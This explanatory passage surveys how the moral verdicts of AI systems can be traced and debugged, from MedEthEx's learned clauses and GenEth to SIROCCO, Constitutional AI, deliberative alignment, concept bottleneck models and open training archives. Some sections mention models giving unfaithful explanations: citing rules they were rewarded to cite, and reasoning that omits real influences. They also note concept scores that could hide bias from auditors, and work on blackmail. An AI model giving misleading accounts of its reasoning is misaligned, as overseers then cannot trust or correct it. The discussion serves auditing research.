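MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering every approved example and no rejected one. The rejected examples are the same four cases with the two actions swapped. The program starts with a clause that accepts everything, then adds minimum differences until the swapped cases no longer fit. If a correct case stops fitting too, it adds another clause. It learned four clauses, and one action is preferable to the other if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause.

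| Clause | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Case it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | At least 3 | 1 |
| 2 | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 | 2 |
| 3 | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 | 3 |
| 4 | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 | 4 |

The individual numbers can also be traced to specific cases. In clause 2, the minimum for avoiding harm excludes the swapped version of case 3, and the minimum for doing good excludes the swapped version of case 4.

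Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any avoidable harm or prevent a great improvement in the patient's quality of life. The dilemma has 18 possible combinations of scores, and Anderson and colleagues report that the rule also covers the 14 that the program wasn't trained on.

They chose logical clauses because a weighted sum, like the one the formula judge used, can't express this rule. Let a be the weight for avoiding harm and c the weight for autonomy, and suppose that doing good isn't a factor. The health worker should try again when a partly autonomous refusal would cause slight harm, which requires 2a > 2c. But the health worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal even if it would cause severe harm, which requires 4a < 3c. No positive weights satisfy both inequalities.

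### The father refuses his tablets

Suppose the father with the heart condition, whose mind is perfectly clear, tells a nurse he will not take any more tablets because a neighbour says they cause blindness. The nurse enters the case as follows.

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Accept | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Trying again meets only clause 3. It fails clauses 1 and 2 because of the −2 for autonomy, and clause 4 because 2 is less than 3. Accepting has the opposite differences (−4, −2 and 2) and meets none of the clauses. So the program recommends trying again. The nurse can trace this recommendation through clause 3 to the man who believed he had no cancer, and judge whether the comparison is fair. It probably is, because both men are refusing treatment because of a false belief.

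Now suppose the program's answer is that the nurse should accept the refusal. Its developers trace the answer to clause 1, which came from the religious patient. The father's belief is a week old and came from a neighbour, so he is a poor match for that patient. Somebody must have entered his decision as fully autonomous. That entry changes the differences for accepting to −4, −2 and 3, which meet clause 1. The developers correct one number in the description of the case and leave the rule unchanged.

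If the description had been right, they could still have checked the clause and the verdict on the case that produced it, both of which they can read. None of the methods for neural networks described so far is as direct.

### When a clause is too broad

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the approach to other subjects. Its program, also called GenEth, starts with no duties, and ethicists add them as cases require. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicists then have to correct a verdict, add a duty that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. Training set C for the formula judge contained a disagreement of this kind between two raters, and fitting the weights averaged it out.

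GenEth's rule for when a car should take control from its driver has five clauses, which came from six cases. Under the first clause, an action is preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative. That clause covers the case of a driver who weaves in and out of his lane on an empty road.

In a case that was not among the six, a child runs into the road and the driver swerves into a clear lane to avoid her. If the car took control and held its lane, it would score 2 higher on lane-keeping and 4 lower on preventing harm than if it left the driver alone. Under the first clause, which mentions only lane-keeping, the car should take control. Under the third, it should leave the driver alone, because that prevents harm. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other.

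An engineer can see how this happened. Nobody was in danger in the weaving driver's case, so nothing required the learner to add a condition about harm. If the ethicists enter the child's case as a seventh, the program has to add a limit on harm or collisions to the first clause. Anderson and Anderson expect this kind of refinement, and say that a rule learned from so few cases does not cover everything a driving system might face.

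Such a rule is easy to check, as a mistake in the paper shows. The paper matches a driver who changes lanes to avoid an obstacle with clause 4 and a driver who is greatly exceeding the speed limit with clause 5. Anyone who compares these numbers with the printed rule can see that they are swapped.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules in four areas by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88 per cent). But 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, and one ethicist, who worked on the project, agreed every time. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers (85 per cent). The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for.

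### What the scores conceal

The verdicts of these programs can be traced back to the scores, but no further. If the nurse gives the father's decision a 2 for autonomy, nothing in the program shows whether she misheard him, dislikes arguing with patients or believes that a neighbour's opinion is as good a reason as a religion. MedEthEx reduces this problem by calculating the scores from users' answers to questions. Ethicists supplied the knowledge behind the questions, so at least part of the scoring can be inspected. But a person still has to notice that the father's fear of blindness matters, which may be the hardest part in a long conversation with a tired carer.

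The scale also contains moral judgements. A weighted sum failed in MedEthEx partly because a fully autonomous refusal counts for only one point more than a partly autonomous one. If a fully autonomous refusal made a difference of 9 instead of 3, weights of 1.1 for avoiding harm, 0.6 for doing good and 1 for autonomy would give the right verdict in all 18 cases. The cases of the four patients don't show which scale is correct.

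Statistical models with readable parts have a similar weakness. Sivill built one that predicts, with 82 per cent accuracy, which way people will steer in simulated accidents. It uses a weight for each of six features, such as whether a potential victim is a child or is kneeling. But the weights also depend on what the modeller assumes before seeing any data, especially when data are scarce, so an investigator who traced a weight only to the drivers' choices could miss one of its sources.

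Another limitation is the rule's narrow scope. The MedEthEx rule later controlled EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and decides when to alert someone, usually a doctor. In EthEl, alerting the doctor replaced MedEthEx's option of trying again to change the patient's mind. If EthEl called the doctor too often, its developers could trace the calls to the case of a man who refused chemotherapy, but they would have to decide whether his case was a good guide to someone who had ignored a reminder.

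Finally, the method needs verdicts that ethicists agree on. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. This is reasonable for a self-driving car, but a general chatbot regularly receives such questions, and declining to answer them is also a decision that somebody may want to trace.

### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, was more doubtful about learning rules. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2006), he argues that ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction and that philosophers have never agreed on the best theory. His two programs work with stored cases and leave the decision to the user.

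The program Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. A person first describes each dilemma in a form the program can process, including the people involved and the reasons for and against telling the truth. The program then matches the reasons and reports which apply to both dilemmas, which apply more strongly to one, and which apply to only one.

Suppose a patient asks his doctor whether he is dying, and a woman asks her friend whether her business plan is any good. The truth would help both the patient and the woman plan ahead. This reason for telling the truth is stronger in the patient's case because he has more at stake. Only the doctor has a professional duty to inform. The user would see these points in English and could check each against the descriptions of the two cases.

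McLaren's other program, SIROCCO, covers professional engineering. Its cases come from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, which publishes its decisions and the parts of the society's code that it relied on. In a case from 1990, a landlord's lawyer hired an engineer to inspect a block of flats. The engineer found structural defects that put the tenants in immediate danger, and the lawyer told him to keep them confidential. The code requires engineers both to protect the public and to keep clients' secrets. The board decided he should have reported the danger.

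To use SIROCCO, a user describes a new case as a sequence of events in a restricted vocabulary. The program looks for stored cases with similar facts, then compares the best candidates more closely, including who did what and in what order. It also uses records of how the board connected each part of the code to particular facts. These records make an abstract duty, such as protecting the public, more concrete by showing which events the board thought relevant to it. The program then lists code provisions and past cases that may be relevant to the new case.

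SIROCCO retrieved relevant material fairly well, but not as well as the ethics board. When it makes a poor suggestion, a developer can find which facts matched and correct the description or the way the program compares cases. The decision is harder to trace because the user makes it. If an engineer reads SIROCCO's list and still stays silent about the defects, the program's records will include the list but not his reasons for ignoring it.

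### Precedents for language models

Describing cases by hand takes a lot of work, but language models can now read cases written in ordinary English. In *Case Repositories* (2023), Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed aligning AI systems with collections of judged cases. Experts identify the details that matter in a subject, a language model helps write variations on real cases, and members of the public judge the cases. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang gave people and language models past decisions to consult before judging a new case. Both matched a community's judgements better with precedents than with written guidelines alone.

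A chatbot could work in this way. When the man asks about his father's tablets, a search program would find the five most similar cases in the collection and place them in the model's instructions. One part of tracing would then be quick, because the developers could remove a case and ask again in seconds, whereas removing a training example means retraining the model.

Reversing a precedent's verdict is a more revealing test. If the collection includes the case of a daughter who wanted to stop her mother's insulin, the developers could change its verdict from "wrong" to "acceptable". A model that relies on this precedent should then become more lenient towards the man. If its answer stays the same, the advice probably came from its training, even if it cites the daughter's case.

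However, the search program is usually a neural network, so the developers may not know why it treated two cases as alike, as with the copying judge. A good collection of cases gives the developers another way to influence the answer, and one they can inspect, but it does not remove what the model learned elsewhere.

### Citing a written principle

Constitutions and model specifications are easier to read than thousands of cases. If Anthropic or OpenAI publishes a principle, an outsider can compare a model's behaviour with it and tell a mistake in the document from a failure to follow it. If a specification required the chatbot always to support a carer's wishes, the chatbot would have been following a bad rule when it gave the advice about the tablets. If the specification prohibited advice to stop essential medicines, the developers would know that the fault arose in getting the model to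 follow it.

Several steps can separate a written principle from the behaviour a model learns. In the original version of Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI (2022), a model wrote a reply, criticised it under a principle drawn at random from a list, and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten replies. Next, a model used the principles to choose the better of two replies, and these choices supplied the scores for reinforcement learning.

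If a developer recorded which principle applied to each rewritten example, they could test a principle's effect by removing all the examples rewritten under it and retraining the model. This experiment would be much better defined than searching a pretraining corpus for the source of an attitude. Constitution-based rewriting succeeded in Anthropic's work on blackmail, which is some evidence that constitutions matter.

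In 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models to reason explicitly about the rules in its specification. A model first answers requests with the relevant part of the specification in its instructions, and refers to the rules in its reasoning. The developers keep the good answers, delete the specification from the instructions, and fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so it learns to recall the rules from memory. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that is given the specification.

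A model trained like this may write that a rule about medical harm applies, and then refuse to tell the man that he can stop. But the rule, like other stated reasons, may not be the cause. The model could have learned to refuse from other examples, and to cite the rule because citing rules was rewarded in training. Developers can test the effect of a rule in the instructions by deleting or reversing it and asking again, but they have to change the training to test a rule that the model learned there.

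General principles also conflict. If a document requires a model both to respect people's autonomy and to prevent serious harm, the model could cite a genuine principle for either answer about the tablets. MedEthEx solved this problem for 18 combinations of scores by learning exactly when one duty outweighs another, but nobody has done the same for everything people ask a chatbot.

### Models with concepts built in

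Another approach keeps the neural network but makes part of it readable. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then use only those concepts to make the final prediction. In one test, a model graded arthritis from knee X-rays by first scoring signs such as bone spurs. If a radiologist corrected one of the scores, the grade changed accordingly.

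A moral judge built this way might score harm, consent and deception, then combine the scores as the formula judge does. If it approved of stopping the tablets, its developers could see whether it had missed the harm or given it too little weight. They could then look for the training examples that produced the faulty part.

In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the concept scores can carry information beyond what their names suggest. For instance, a network could learn to output 0.71 for harm when the user is a woman and 0.73 when the user is a man, and the final stage could use the difference in its decision. An auditor would miss the bias because both scores would look sensible.

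Guide Labs, a start-up, has tried to build concepts into a full language model. It released Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in February 2026, and says that anyone can trace each part of the model's output to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to training data. The model's internal activity passes through about 33,000 concepts that the company defined in advance and about 100,000 that the model found during training. A remainder carries whatever the concepts miss. The three parts are added together to produce the score for each possible next token:

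score = defined concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Because this is a sum, developers can remove one concept and calculate exactly how the score changes at this last step. With an ordinary model, they would have to find the concept with a probe or a sparse autoencoder and then test whether the model used it.

According to Guide Labs, the concepts account for more than 84 per cent of the contribution to the model's predictions. The remainder contributes up to 16 per cent, which might be enough to hold a link between tiredness and permission to stop caring. People also have to name the discovered concepts, and they can name them wrongly. Within the model, a large neural network still determines how active each concept is, so Steerling-8B might show that "reassurance" raised the probability of the bad advice without showing why the man's message activated it.

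According to Guide Labs, the model's data tracing shows how the concepts in a passage are distributed across its training sources, such as Wikipedia or scientific papers. This identifies where a concept is common but doesn't measure a source's influence on the model. For example, a source could contain a lot of reassurance without having affected when the model offers it. A retraining test on the passages most closely linked to a concept would show whether they influenced the model.

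According to the company's own figures, Steerling-8B has about the same general abilities as models trained on two to seven times as much data, so building in concepts may reduce capability less than one might expect. The figures don't measure whether the concepts help anyone find the source of bad moral advice. An outside group could test that by planting a fault in the training data and asking investigators to find it.

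### Publishing everything used in training

Openness makes decisions easier to retrace under any design. Companies often release a model's parameters without its training data, so outsiders can study how the model reaches its answers but not where its behaviour came from. Xiao and Aranguri could trace OLMo 2's harmful replies to particular preference pairs, and check this by retraining, only because Ai2 publishes its training data and saved copies of the model.

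In 2023, EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 saved copies of each. Researchers can therefore find out exactly which text a model received between two copies. In a demonstration, EleutherAI went back to copies from late in training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training. The resulting models scored lower on tests of gender stereotyping. The experiment repeated only the last part of training, so it needed much less computation than starting again.

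An investigator still has to search such an archive with the attribution methods described earlier, but when those methods give conflicting results, the archive makes it possible to settle by experiment which is right. Outsiders cannot do this for the most capable models, because the developers don't publish the training data. Outsiders who want to be able to retrace a model's decisions therefore have to work with a less capable model for now.

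### A minimum level of interpretability

Since every design has costs, it would help to know how much openness a given system needs. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, offer an answer. They arrange systems on a rough ladder, according to how hard each level is to build:

1. A black box, with no view of how it decides.
2. A black box with explanations added afterwards.
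3. Algorithmic transparency, a formal understanding of how the system learns, such as proof that training will settle down.
4. Decomposability, an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea argue that a system needs more interpretability as its abilities and the number of people it affects grow. A black box can be acceptable for a narrow task if its explanations or sequences of decisions are consistent across important groups of people. A system with one purpose needs guarantees about its behaviour, which can be logical rules or limits on probabilities. A general-purpose system also needs to produce explanations while it works, and if several kinds of people depend on it, each should get an explanation they can use. Vijayaraghavan and Badea also advise against systems that learn their morals entirely from examples, and recommend keeping the moral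 objective separate from the performance objective. They describe all of this as provisional because the evidence is limited.

The proposal works fairly well for detecting faults. For the bank's mortgage model, a check for consistency across groups would have exposed the unequal treatment of black applicants before anyone sued. With separate objectives, the chatbot's developers could have seen whether a reply scored well because it was safe or because it was pleasant.

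Vijayaraghavan and Badea describe interpretability as a debugging tool, but none of the ladder's four levels requires a developer to keep the training examples or to connect a behaviour with them. The formula judge is at the top of the ladder, yet its developers could not tell whether it had learned from training set A or training set B, which needed different repairs. Algorithmic transparency comes closest to helping, since it concerns learning, but a proof that training converges is equally true of both sets.

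Another weakness of the requirement for general-purpose systems is that, for large language models, the proposal relies largely on written reasoning for intuitive explanations. A chatbot that explained each piece of advice in clear steps might appear to meet the standard, but later tests have found that such explanations often omit factors that influenced the answer.

MedEthEx's developers could repair it because they could read its rule and had kept the four patient cases, the verdicts and the link from each clause to its case. A minimum standard for debugging could require equivalent records for other systems. For the chatbot, these would include the fine-tuning conversations, the model's scored attempts and the instructions given to raters. Most of these records cost little to keep compared with the training that produced them, and nobody can recreate them reliably afterwards.
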